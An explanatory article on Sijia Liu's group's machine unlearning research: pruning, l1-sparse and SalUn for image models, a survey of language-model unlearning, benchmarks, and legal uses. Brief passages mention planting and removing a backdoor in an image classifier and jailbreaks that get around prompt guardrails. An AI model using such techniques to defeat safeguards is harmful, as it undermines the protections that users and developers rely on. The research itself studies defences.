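# Sijia Liu's machine unlearning research and its link to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab

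## What is machine unlearning, and what is Sijia Liu's part in it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen data, or a chosen body of knowledge, no longer influences it. This is difficult because a trained model does not store the effect of each example separately. A hospital can erase a patient from a database by deleting a row. But if it has also trained a neural network on that database, every patient's record has slightly shifted a very large number of weights (the adjustable numbers that determine the network's behaviour).

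Privacy law gave researchers their first reason to work on machine unlearning. European data protection law includes a "right to be forgotten", and a company that deletes a person's data from its files but keeps using a model trained on it has arguably only partly honored that right. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang used the phrase "machine unlearning" in a paper's title in 2015. Researchers have since applied the idea beyond privacy to remove the effects of poisoned training data, stop image generators from producing nudity, and remove copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from language models.

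Sijia Liu, a computer scientist at Michigan State University with a long connection to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, leads one of the groups that shaped the field. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that setting most of a network's weights to zero makes forgetting easier. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) changes only the weights that matter most for the data to be forgotten. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys unlearning for the systems behind chatbots.

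### Exact and approximate unlearning

Suppose a developer has trained a model and is then asked to remove some of the training examples. Those examples are the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. (In the two image papers, these are the "forgetting dataset" and the "remaining dataset".) The developer wants a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

The most direct way to unlearn is to discard the forget set and retrain the model from scratch on the retain set. This is called exact unlearning, and the papers call both the procedure and the resulting model "Retrain". The new model's weights cannot depend on the forget set because it was not used to train them. Retraining a small image classifier takes under an hour, but retraining a large language model is rarely practical. Fan and colleagues left Retrain out of one of their image-generation comparisons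 because it needed too much computing. The developer must also still have the whole training set, and Liu and colleagues point out that each new unlearning request would require another complete retraining.

Approximate unlearning updates the existing weights to try to get close to the model that retraining would have produced. It takes less computation than retraining but usually comes without any guarantee. As a compromise, some researchers have developed certified methods, which come with proofs. Many of these borrow from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much any single example can affect a result. Jia and colleagues object that the proofs typically need strong assumptions about the model and the training algorithm, and that the methods can still do poorly against practical attacks. Liu's group works on approximate unlearning and evaluates its methods by experiment.

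Four older approximate methods recur throughout this work as baselines:

- Fine-tuning continues training the original model on the retain set for a few more passes, in the hope that whatever it no longer practises will fade.
- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, moving the weights in the direction that increases the model's error there.
- Random labelling attaches wrong labels, picked at random, to the forget set and trains the model on them.
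- Influence unlearning estimates by calculation how the weights would have come out had the forget set been missing.

For the last of these, Jia and colleagues derive an update of the form θᵤ ≈ θₒ + H⁻¹g, where θₒ is the original weights and θᵤ the unlearned ones. The term g is a weighted sum of gradients, the directions in which each example's error rises fastest. Examples in the forget set have a positive weight and retained examples a small negative one, so the step raises error on the first group and slightly lowers it on the second. H is the Hessian, a matrix describing how sharply the training error curves around θₒ, and its inverse rescales the step accordingly. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the group uses an estimate that takes less computation. This adds a second approximation to an update that is already approximate, which may be part of why Fan and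 colleagues found the method so sensitive to its settings.

### What counts as having forgotten

Most of the group's classifier experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and horses, and ResNet-18, a modest image-recognition network. In class-wise forgetting, the forget set is every training image of one class. In random data forgetting, it is a random sample from all the classes, usually a tenth of the training images. The two forget sets are about the same size, since one class is also about a tenth of CIFAR-10. But they pose very different problems, and this difference explains why the obvious way of scoring unlearning is wrong.

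An obvious measure of forgetting is unlearning accuracy (UA), which is one minus the model's accuracy on the forget set. In class-wise forgetting, UA should be as high as possible, because a model retrained without any airplanes never predicts "airplane" and so has a UA of 100%. In random forgetting, however, the retrained model's UA was only 5.41%. It had never trained on the forgotten images, but it had trained on plenty of similar ones, so it classified nearly 95% of them correctly, about the same as its accuracy on fresh test images. A method that drove UA to 50% in this case would have damaged the model, and the model's unusual outputs on the deleted examples might even have revealed which ones they were. Jia and colleagues therefore set closeness to Retrain as the target on every measure of accuracy or privacy, and Fan and colleagues followed them.

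UA is one of five measures. The second uses a membership inference attack (MIA), a test that predicts from a model's confidence whether a given example was in its training data. The researchers train the attack on a balanced mix of retained images, which the model was trained on, and test images, which it was not. They then apply the attack to the forget set and record the share of images it labels as unseen. The third and fourth measures are accuracy on the retain set and accuracy on test images, excluding any from a forgotten class. The fifth is running time.

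In random forgetting, the retrained model had never seen the images to be forgotten, but its MIA score was only 13.12%, which means the attack wrongly classified about 87% of them as seen. The attack is therefore a weak detector of leftover traces in this setting, and an MIA score means little unless it is compared with Retrain's.

Jia and colleagues average each method's distance from Retrain on the four measures other than time. They call the result "Disparity Average", and the later paper calls it the average gap. Lower is better. The table gives their class-wise results for the unpruned network, in percentages averaged over ten trials. It also includes a baseline called Fisher forgetting, which adds random noise to the weights in amounts that depend on a statistic computed from the retain set.

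| Method | UA | MIA | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.83 | 0.00 | 43.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.53 | 75.00 | 99.87 | 94.31 | 25.78 | 2.52 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.08 | 94.03 | 92.60 | 86.64 | 7.12 | 0.33 |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.93 | 100.00 | 99.45 | 94.18 | 5.32 | 38.91 |
| Influence unlearning | 87.82 | 95.96 | 97.98 | 91.42 | 5.41 | 3.25 |

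Fine-tuning is about 17 times faster than retraining and almost matches Retrain on the images that the developer wants to keep, with gaps of 0.13 points on the retain set and 0.52 on test images. But it fails on the forget set. The UA gap is 77.47 points, which means that the network still correctly labels more than three quarters of the images in the class it was supposed to forget. The MIA gap is 25.00, and the average of the four gaps is 25.78.

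This is probably because the original network already fits the retained images almost perfectly, so more training on them makes only small corrections, none aimed at the forgotten class. Gradient ascent targets the forget set directly and takes twenty seconds, but it does nothing to protect performance on the other images and lowers test accuracy by about eight points. Fisher forgetting keeps accuracy high but takes nearly as long as retraining from scratch, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

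An average like this can make a method look better than it is, because half of it comes from measures on which an untouched model already does well. In random forgetting, the original model would have a UA near zero, an MIA score somewhere between zero and Retrain's, and almost no gap on the other two measures. Its average gap would be roughly 4.6 at worst, so single-digit gaps in this setting are less impressive than they look next to 25.78. Jia and colleagues report 2.74 for fine-tuning, 4.07 for influence unlearning, 4.26 for gradient ascent and 5.08 for Fisher forgetting. Fine-tuning, the worst method for forgetting a class, is therefore the best of the four for forgetting a random sample. Influence unlearning and gradient ascent barely improve on leaving the model alone, and Fisher forgetting does worse.

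Baseline results also vary between papers. Fan and colleagues ran the same test, with a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, and their Retrain model had nearly the same UA as in the earlier paper, at 5.24%. But their fine-tuning baseline scored 0.63%, against 6.83% in the earlier paper, and gradient ascent scored 0.69%, against 7.54%. Jiancheng Liu and Sijia Liu worked on both papers. The differences probably come from choices such as the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, since either method does almost nothing if the setting is gentle enough. Fan and colleagues also criticize existing methods as unstable, both across settings and as the forget set grows. A new method's lead over these baselines therefore depends partly on how well researchers tuned them.

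### Liu, Michigan State and the MIT-IBM lab

Liu received his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Syracuse University in 2016, then was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Michigan for a little over a year. His CV lists him as a research staff member at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab from January 2018 to December 2020. He moved to Michigan State as an assistant professor in January 2021 and became an associate professor in July 2025. Schmidt Sciences, on its page *Sijia Liu*, gives his current title as Red Cedar Distinguished Associate Professor; "Red Cedar Distinguished" is an honour that Michigan State awards for research. Since October 2021 he has also been an affiliated professor at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which lists him on its own page, *Sijia Liu*, as an "affiliated PI" (principal investigator).

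IBM and MIT set up the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab on MIT's campus in 2017 for joint research on artificial intelligence. In April 2026 they relaunched it as the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and added quantum computing to its scope, according to the joint announcement in Sazinsky (2026), *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*.

All three unlearning works date from after Liu left the lab's staff, so calling them "MIT-IBM research" would overstate the connection. There is still a link, because Liu lists IBM Research as his second affiliation on each, after Michigan State, and each has at least one other author from IBM Research: Parikshit Ram on the sparsity paper, Dennis Wei on SalUn, and Nathalie Baracaldo and Kush Varshney on the survey. Several of these colleagues also co-wrote the group's later unlearning papers.

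The papers mostly credit funders other than the lab. For the sparsity paper, the Michigan State authors acknowledge an award from Cisco, the networking company, and grants from the US National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office. For SalUn, they acknowledge Cisco and the National Science Foundation. Neither paper thanks the lab. The survey thanks it for "their support in this project", without specifying whether that meant funding, computing or staff time, and its Michigan State authors again name the National Science Foundation and Cisco as their funders. "Lab-affiliated" fairly describes Liu and a standing collaboration with IBM researchers, but it does not mean that the work was done at the lab or that the lab was its main funder.

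Sijia Liu's students did much of the work. Jinghan Jia and Jiancheng Liu are equal lead authors on the sparsity paper, as are Chongyu Fan and Jiancheng Liu on SalUn. Jiancheng Liu is listed second on both papers, and Sijia Liu is listed last, the usual place for the senior author. Sijia Liu is the first author on the survey, followed by Yuanshun Yao of ByteDance and Jia, who contributed equally.

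In *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, his slides for a December 2025 webinar, Liu divides the group's programme into optimization (how to unlearn), model (where in the network to do it) and data (which examples to use, and how many). He puts both the sparsity paper and SalUn under "model".

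## How do pruning and weight selection help a model forget?

Liu's group has tried two ways to make approximate unlearning easier by restricting which weights take part. Jia and colleagues set most of the weights to zero. Fan and colleagues keep every weight but normally let unlearning change only half of them.

### Prune first, then unlearn

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero and keeping them there. The share set to zero is the network's sparsity. Engineers usually prune to save memory and computing, and they can often remove most of the weights with little loss of accuracy. In the recipe Jia and colleagues call "prune first, then unlearn", the developer prunes the trained network and then runs an ordinary unlearning method, such as fine-tuning, on what is left. In his slides for a 2023 talk, *Empowering Machine Unlearning through Model Sparsity*, Liu gives the intuition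 that a sparse network has fewer weights to correct.

The pruning method affects how well a model can later unlearn. One-shot magnitude pruning ranks the trained weights by absolute size and zeroes the smallest ones all at once. Iterative magnitude pruning removes a few at a time and retrains the network after each cut, which usually gives a more accurate sparse network. But each round of training uses the whole dataset, including the images the developer wants to remove (the forget set), so the pattern of surviving weights comes to fit those images. Jia and colleagues found that unlearning scores on iteratively pruned networks got worse as sparsity rose. Iterative pruning also takes the most computing.

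SynFlow, a third method, chooses which weights to prune before training and without using any data, so the forget set cannot influence the choice. The group still preferred one-shot pruning because its results came closer to Retrain. This is a compromise, since one-shot pruning ranks weights that were trained partly on the forget set.

The table gives the average gap from Retrain on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, before and after pruning 95% of the weights.

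| Method | One class, unpruned | One class, 95% pruned | Random tenth, unpruned | Random tenth, 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 25.78 | 11.50 | 2.74 | 1.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.12 | 6.41 | 4.26 | 3.05 |
| Fisher forgetting | 5.32 | 1.98 | 5.08 | 4.50 |
| Influence unlearning | 5.41 | 1.10 | 4.07 | 3.08 |

Pruning narrows every gap. The biggest change is in fine-tuning's unlearning accuracy on a forgotten class, which rises from 22.53% to 73.64%, but the pruned network still correctly classifies about a quarter of the images it was supposed to forget.

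Pruning can also lower accuracy. The retrained network's test accuracy falls from 94.83% to 91.80% at 95% sparsity. Gradient ascent does more damage to the retained classes in a pruned network, where accuracy on the retain set is 87.74%, compared with 92.60% in the unpruned network.

The gaps in the pruned columns are also relative to an easier standard, a retrained network with the same sparsity. Against the unpruned Retrain, gradient ascent on the pruned network has an average gap of 7.17 in class-wise forgetting, slightly worse than the 7.12 it had without pruning. The other three methods still improve a lot against this stricter standard, with gaps of about 11.0 for fine-tuning, 1.6 for Fisher forgetting and 1.9 for influence unlearning.

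CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 was also the setting where fine-tuning improved most, with unlearning accuracy rising by 51 points. It rose only from 28.00% to 34.94% on VGG-16, an older network design, and from 49.76% to 57.84% on the larger ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, it rose from 63.60% to 74.66% at 83% sparsity.

### What the error bound proves

Jia and colleagues back the recipe with a mathematical result, Proposition 2. Suppose a developer uses gradient ascent to remove one training image. This cancels the image's direct effect on the weights. But each training step also shifts the point at which the network computes its later gradients, and gradient ascent does not undo these knock-on effects. The proposition limits the error that they leave:

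e(m) = O(η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖₂ · σ(m))

Here e(m) is the distance between the weights after gradient ascent and the weights after retraining. The mask m has a 1 for each surviving weight and a 0 for each pruned one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the term in double bars is how far the surviving weights moved during training, from θ₀ to θₜ. The learning rate is η, the number of training steps is t, and σ(m) is the sharpest curvature of the training error among the surviving weights. The O means "at most a constant multiple of".

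Pruning lowers the bound because replacing entries of a fixed list with zeros can only reduce its Euclidean length. If every weight had moved equally far, 95% sparsity would cut the distance to √0.05, or about 22%, of its former value. The real reduction is probably smaller, since magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, which may have moved less than average.

A lower upper bound on the error does not prove that the error itself is lower. The remaining weights may also change more to make up for the pruned ones, in which case the bound might not fall. The proof assumes that the mask is fixed in advance, although one-shot pruning chooses it after training. The proof also drops all terms with higher powers of the learning rate. It compares two networks with the same mask, so it does not cover the distance to an ordinary retrained network.

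The experiments go well beyond the proposition. They removed thousands of images at once, and pruning mostly helped methods other than gradient ascent, which gained the least of the four methods in class-wise forgetting. In his slides, Liu puts the bound under the heading "Provable guarantee", which is too strong for an approximate upper limit on the error from deleting one image. The measured improvements are better evidence for pruning than the proposition is.

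### A penalty instead of a cut

The group's second method, l1-sparse unlearning, does not need a separate pruning step. It fine-tunes the original network on the retain set and adds a penalty for large weights:

θᵤ = argmin over θ of [ L(θ; θₒ, retain set) + γ‖θ‖₁ ]

L is the loss for fine-tuning, which starts from the original weights θₒ, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. γ sets how strongly the penalty pushes weights towards zero. Shrinking a weight that helps with the retained images raises the loss, which counteracts the penalty. Nothing counteracts it for a weight that helps only with the forgotten images, so that weight shrinks. This is probably why the method forgets so much better than fine-tuning alone.

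In class-wise forgetting on CIFAR-10, l1-sparse reached an unlearning accuracy of 100%, against 22.53% for plain fine-tuning. The "77%" gain in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points. Test accuracy was 93.40%, 1.43 points below Retrain, and the run took 2.53 minutes, about the same time as fine-tuning.

This result carried over to other settings better than pruning did. Unlearning accuracy rose from 15.00% to 93.11% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and from 63.60% to 99.85% on ImageNet. On a Swin Transformer, which has a quite different design, it rose from 8.56% to 98.80%. The gain on ImageNet came with lower retained accuracy, 68.07% compared with 71.75% for Retrain.

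The penalty has to fade during the run. Jia and colleagues compared three schedules for its strength, γ, when forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Their scores give average gaps of 3.33 with a constant γ, 3.16 with a growing one and 1.56 with one that decays steadily. Plain fine-tuning had a gap of 2.74, so the constant and growing schedules did worse than using no penalty. With the decaying schedule, the network first sheds weights, then recovers accuracy on the retained images in later passes.

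The group also tried the method on problems other than privacy. In one test, they planted a backdoor by adding a small patch to a tenth of the training images and giving them a wrong label, so the trained network misclassified any image with the patch. L1-sparse largely removed the backdoor and kept most of the network's normal accuracy. In another test, they made an ImageNet network forget 300 classes before reusing it to recognize pet breeds. Accuracy rose from 85.70% to 86.26%, about what retraining achieved in twice the time.

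Jia and colleagues note that L1-sparse has no provable guarantee, because the penalty only encourages sparsity, and that they tested their methods mainly on images, leaving language models to later work.

### SalUn's mask

Fan and colleagues give two reasons for moving away from sparsity. Finding a good sparse pattern is hard for some networks, including image generators, and a developer may not want to release a sparse model that performs worse. Their method, SalUn (saliency unlearning), picks out the weights that matter most for the forget set without pruning the network.

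To find them, SalUn computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set at the original weights. A large gradient, positive or negative, means that a small change in that weight would noticeably change the model's error on the forgotten examples. The weight saliency map, or mask, has a 1 wherever the gradient's absolute size reaches a threshold and a 0 elsewhere. The default threshold is the median, which selects half of the weights. The unlearned weights are then

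θᵤ = m ⊙ (θₒ + Δθ) + (1 − m) ⊙ θₒ

where Δθ is the change that unlearning makes. Take an invented network with four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Gradient on the forget set | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change that unlearning would make | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Value after the masked update | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

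The absolute gradients are 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, with a median of 0.4, so only weights 1 and 3 are allowed to change. One-shot pruning to 50% sparsity would instead zero weights 2 and 3, because they are the smallest in magnitude, regardless of their connection to the forget set.

The mask can be combined with any unlearning method, and the group got its best results with random labelling. For classifiers, SalUn trains the selected weights simultaneously on images to be forgotten, with random wrong labels, and on retained images, with their correct labels. A number α sets how much the retained images count.

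A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly subtracting the noise that its network predicts, guided by a prompt. To make the model forget a prompt, SalUn trains the network to predict for that prompt what it would predict for a different one. It also trains the network as usual on the retain set to preserve its ability to generate other pictures.

On CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues report an average gap of 1.15 for SalUn and 2.26 for l1-sparse when forgetting a random tenth of the training images, and 2.65 and 5.72 when forgetting half. But the two methods tie at 0.56 when forgetting a whole class. With a Swin Transformer and half the data to forget, SalUn reduced accuracy on the retained images to 76.25%, compared with 100% for Retrain.

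The paper's abstract reports "a 0.2% gap" from exact unlearning on CIFAR-10. This appears to be the gap in unlearning accuracy when the model forgets half the data. SalUn scored 7.75% and Retrain 7.91%, a difference of 0.16 points. That is the smallest of the four gaps in the test, and SalUn's accuracy on the retained images was 94.28%, 5.72 points below Retrain's. The average gap of 2.65 points is therefore a fairer summary.

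Some of the comparison figures at 50% also look unreliable. The paper gives l1-sparse a mean unlearning accuracy of 1.44% over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 6.33. Unlearning accuracy cannot be negative, so ten trials with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 4.6. For random labelling without a mask, the main results give an average gap of 6.65 and the appendix gives 4.95, apparently because the appendix repeats the scores from the 10% test. SalUn's gap of 2.65 is smaller than both, but the size of its lead at 50% is uncertain.

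### How much depends on tuning

The two papers report different unlearning accuracies for plain fine-tuning, and Fan and colleagues report a third, 11.38%, in the first round of an experiment on repeated unlearning requests. The table compares these three runs with fine-tuning under SalUn's mask. All four runs remove a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. Retrain's unlearning accuracy is between 5.2% and 5.5%.

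| Fine-tuning run | Unlearning accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, main comparison | 0.63 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 3.78 |
| Fan and colleagues, with SalUn's mask | 5.33 | 96.06 | 89.89 | 2.37 |
| Jia and colleagues | 6.83 | 96.61 | 90.13 | 2.74 |
| Fan and colleagues, repeated requests | 11.38 | 91.46 | 86.97 | 6.70 |

The three unmasked runs look like one method at three strengths, since the more the network forgets, the more accuracy it loses elsewhere. Different learning rates would produce this pattern, and both groups chose theirs by searching a range. The masked run scores nearly the same as the unmasked run by Jia and colleagues. Fan and colleagues report that the mask improves fine-tuning from 3.78 to 2.37, but much of that improvement may therefore come from stronger settings.

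The evidence for the mask is stronger with random labelling, where it cuts the average gap from 7.15 to 1.15. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the membership inference score. Without the mask, the attack labels 37.36% of the forgotten images as unseen, far above Retrain's 12.88%, presumably because training on wrong labels makes the network's confidence on those images unusually low. With the mask, the figure falls to 14.39%, while the gap in unlearning accuracy hardly changes.

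L1-sparse may also have been at a disadvantage in the comparison with SalUn. Jia and colleagues, who invented l1-sparse, settled on a γ of about 0.0005, but Fan and colleagues searched only between 0.000001 and 0.0001. If both papers scale the penalty in the same way, that search excluded the recommended value. With that value, l1-sparse had an average gap of 1.56 in the earlier paper, much closer to SalUn's 1.15 than the 2.26 in the later one.

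*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) retested both methods on forgetting random CIFAR-10 images and found gaps of 1.21 for SalUn and 2.38 for l1-sparse. The ranking is therefore repeatable, but the retest does not show that l1-sparse was run with its best settings. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* that approximate methods can get sharply worse with poor settings.

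The SalUn paper's classifier tests compare its mask with no mask, so they don't show whether randomly chosen weights would work as well. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison for forgetting a class in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They found that the forgotten class was equally recoverable from the network's internal activity with SalUn's mask, a random mask of equal size or no mask.

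### Image generators

SalUn's clearest advance over the older methods is in image generation. Fan and colleagues first tested those methods on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the class to forget. Gradient ascent and random labelling ruined images of other classes, while the model still generated airplanes after fine-tuning or l1-sparse. SalUn removed the airplanes in 1,000 training steps, compared with 80,000 for retraining, and kept the quality of the other images close to the retrained model's.

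The group did test a random mask for image generation. With that mask, the model sometimes produced pure noise when asked for an airplane, and its pictures of other classes got worse. This is direct evidence that the choice of weights matters for this task, though it comes only from sample pictures from one small model. The number of weights matters too. The model still generated airplanes when SalUn could change only a tenth of the weights, and picture quality fell when it could change nine tenths.

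The next test used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes such as churches and golf balls. The group removed one class at a time and had a separate classifier judge the pictures. Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures generated from a prompt for the forgotten class that the classifier does not assign to that class. SalUn averaged 99.82%, barely ahead of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) at 99.40% and far ahead of Forget-Me-Not at 42.54%, both earlier methods built for diffusion models. ESD did better on two of the ten classes. SalUn also had better average picture quality on the remaining classes, with an FID score of 1.22 against ESD's 1.49 (lower is better), but ESD scored better on four classes.

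For the nudity test, the group generated 800 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" and 800 of a person wearing clothes, then trained Stable Diffusion to treat the first prompt like the second. They tested the retrained model on I2P, a published collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and counted exposed body parts with an automatic detector. SalUn produced the fewest exposed body parts in every category, and its lead over ESD was largest for breasts.

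The abstract gives a figure of "nearly 100% unlearning accuracy" for preventing harmful images, but the paper's percentages of that kind are for object classes, and its nudity results are counts. I2P is a fixed set of prompts that were not written to defeat this model, so it does not test whether the unlearning holds up against a user who deliberately tries to get around it.

In their appendix, Fan and colleagues say that SalUn's use on language and graph data needs further study, as do its effects on fairness, privacy and security. In their conference slides, they also list "fine-grained masking methods" among the limitations, without elaborating. SalUn, like l1-sparse, has no provable guarantee, but they don't mention this in either list.

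## What changes with language models, and is unlearning a safety and copyright tool?

In the image experiments, the researchers knew exactly which pictures to remove, and they could retrain the network to see what the right result looked like. Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that neither holds for a large language model, so unlearning needs a broader definition. They define it as efficiently removing the influence of chosen "unlearning targets", and the associated capabilities, without harming the model's performance on anything else. A target can be a set of documents, a concept or a skill.

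### Why the image-model definition strains

To make a chatbot forget Harry Potter, a developer would have to find the novels in its training data, along with the reviews, fan discussions and news articles that describe them, which usually aren't labeled as related. Liu and colleagues therefore allow the forget set to contain text the model may never have trained on, such as passages written to represent the concept. The forget set then only gives examples of what to forget, and the method has to generalize from them.

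Even finding the original documents is hard. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a July 2025 meeting between researchers and data protection regulators. The experts there thought a developer could train a classifier to find every passage from the first Harry Potter book, but that doing this for every copyrighted book may not be feasible.

Without a retrained model, researchers also lose their standard of comparison. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) don't use a retrained model as a direct reference. They ask only that the model stop memorizing the forget set and keep everything else. But it is often unclear how a model should respond once it has forgotten something. For example, Ken Ziyu Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, asks what a language model should say Joe Biden is if it has to forget that he is a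 politician.

The TOFU benchmark gets around this with invented facts. Its creators had GPT-4 write profiles of fictitious authors and trained a language model on them. An unlearning method then has to remove what the model learned about some of these authors. For comparison, researchers can train the original model on only the remaining profiles, which is far easier than retraining a language model from scratch. But *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark study from Sijia Liu's group, reports that the extra training substantially lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, so unlearning starts from an already weakened model.

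The last difficulty is the unlearning scope, the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should still know. Liu and colleagues recommend testing it with hard cases on both sides. Paraphrases, translations and questions that combine several facts fall inside the boundary. The researchers cite evidence that unlearning with English examples alone may not carry over to other languages. Neighbouring subjects, such as econometrics when the target is economics, fall just outside the boundary. Some cases have no clear answer because facts imply one another, and someone has to decide which implications the model should also forget.

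### The objective and the replacement answer

Liu and colleagues give a common formulation of the problem, which they do not present as the only or best one:

minimize over θ: average over the forget set of ℓ(y_f | x; θ) + λ × average over the retain set of ℓ(y | x; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and x is a prompt. The loss ℓ is low when the model gives a high probability to the answer in front of the bar. For a retained prompt, that answer is the ordinary one, y, and for a prompt in the forget set, it is y_f, the answer the developer wants after unlearning. λ sets how much the retained material counts. At λ = 0, which the developer must use if there is no retain set, nothing in the formula protects the rest of the model. If λ is very large, the model hardly changes.

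The developer still has to choose y_f. One option is a refusal such as "I don't know", but a model that learns this too broadly will also refuse harmless questions. Another is substitute text, which Eldan and Russinovich used in a 2023 attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter. They replaced distinctive terms with generic ones, so that "Quidditch" became "Skyball". Liu and colleagues warn that such answers make unlearning harder to distinguish from hallucination, in which a model presents falsehoods as fact.

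The developer can also specify no answer and only make the original one less likely, as gradient ascent does. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, and the model can collapse into uselessness. Negative preference optimization (NPO) was designed to slow this down. Its loss on a forgotten text simplifies to

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, and β is a setting. The loss approaches zero as r does, so the pressure fades. With β = 1, once the text is a hundredth as likely as before, the push on its log-probability is about 2% of what it was at the start. Gradient ascent would still be pushing at full strength.

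Fan, Wang and colleagues sort twelve methods into three families:

- Divergence-driven methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's.
- Representation misalignment scrambles the model's internal activity. The best-known example, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that forget-set text produces activity close to a scaled random vector.
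- Rejection-based methods train the model to refuse questions about the target.

The earlier survey also covers localization, which means identifying the layers, neurons or weights that matter most for the target before unlearning it, as SalUn does for images. Liu and colleagues expect localization to make unlearning more efficient and effective. However, Habbati and colleagues found that a random mask did as well as SalUn's at forgetting an image class, which is a reason for caution.

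### Prompts and filters

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add an instruction to the prompt or a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which such guardrails matched methods that retrain the weights. But they argue that guardrails may not yield "genuinely unlearned models" and could give weaker results, because users can get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

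The jailbreak evidence does not distinguish the two approaches very well, since Sijia Liu and colleagues elsewhere cite the same two papers to show that unlearning in general is vulnerable. Ken Liu guesses that changing the weights is better for steering a model and resisting attacks, but he calls this "very much up for debate".

Changing the weights has two other advantages. A prompt that tells a model to forget an obscure person's address may have to contain the address, which the model could then leak. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that filters do not come with a model whose weights are public, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

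### Removing data or removing a capability

Liu and colleagues group the uses of unlearning by whether the goal is to remove the influence of data or to remove a capability. Removing the influence of data matters most for copyright and privacy, where the complaint is that a company trained on something it should not have used. Safety is the main reason to remove a capability, because the concern there is what the model can do, regardless of which data it learned from.

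The main benchmarks test the removal of either data or a capability. TOFU covers data about particular people, and MUSE covers news articles and the Harry Potter books. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests a capability with more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After successful unlearning, a model should do badly on these questions while keeping its scores on general knowledge. Fan, Wang and colleagues prefer WMDP partly because it doesn't require first training the model on the material to be forgotten.

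They also found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success, because it measures which option a model picks, not what it writes in answer to an open question. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) argues more broadly that properties shared by many of the benchmarks can make a method look like an advance when it is not. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) combines nine algorithms and sixteen measures in one framework and still reports that the ranking of methods depends on how they are compared. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method would satisfy a court or stop a determined user.

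### Copyright and privacy

Regulators sometimes order a company to destroy a model trained on unlawfully obtained data, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. Liu and colleagues propose unlearning as "a viable alternative", because it would remove the effect of that data and leave the rest of the model intact.

Their main example is WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company and its subsidiary Kurbo had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without parental permission. Liu and colleagues say the agency called for the app's destruction. According to the FTC, the settlement required the companies to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

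*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), an article from the law firm Wiley, quotes the FTC's order as covering "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using the children's data. An approximately unlearned model starts from weights trained on that data, so on a plain reading the order would still cover it. Unlearning could replace disgorgement only if regulators wrote their orders differently.

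Copyright adds the problem of tracing a model's output to its source. Liu and colleagues note that when a chatbot produces Harry Potter material, it may have learned it from the books or from online discussions of them, or a search tool may have fetched it while the chatbot was answering. Removing the books from the training data addresses only the first source. Eldan and Russinovich aimed to stop their model from producing Harry Potter content wherever it had learned it, which is closer to removing a capability, even though the motive was copyright.

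Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, take this point much further. (Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford co-wrote both their paper and the survey.) They argue that a model may still produce similar outputs after data is removed, and that suppressing those outputs does not remove the data. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's photographs of the character, so even perfect removal of the unlicensed images would not have prevented this.

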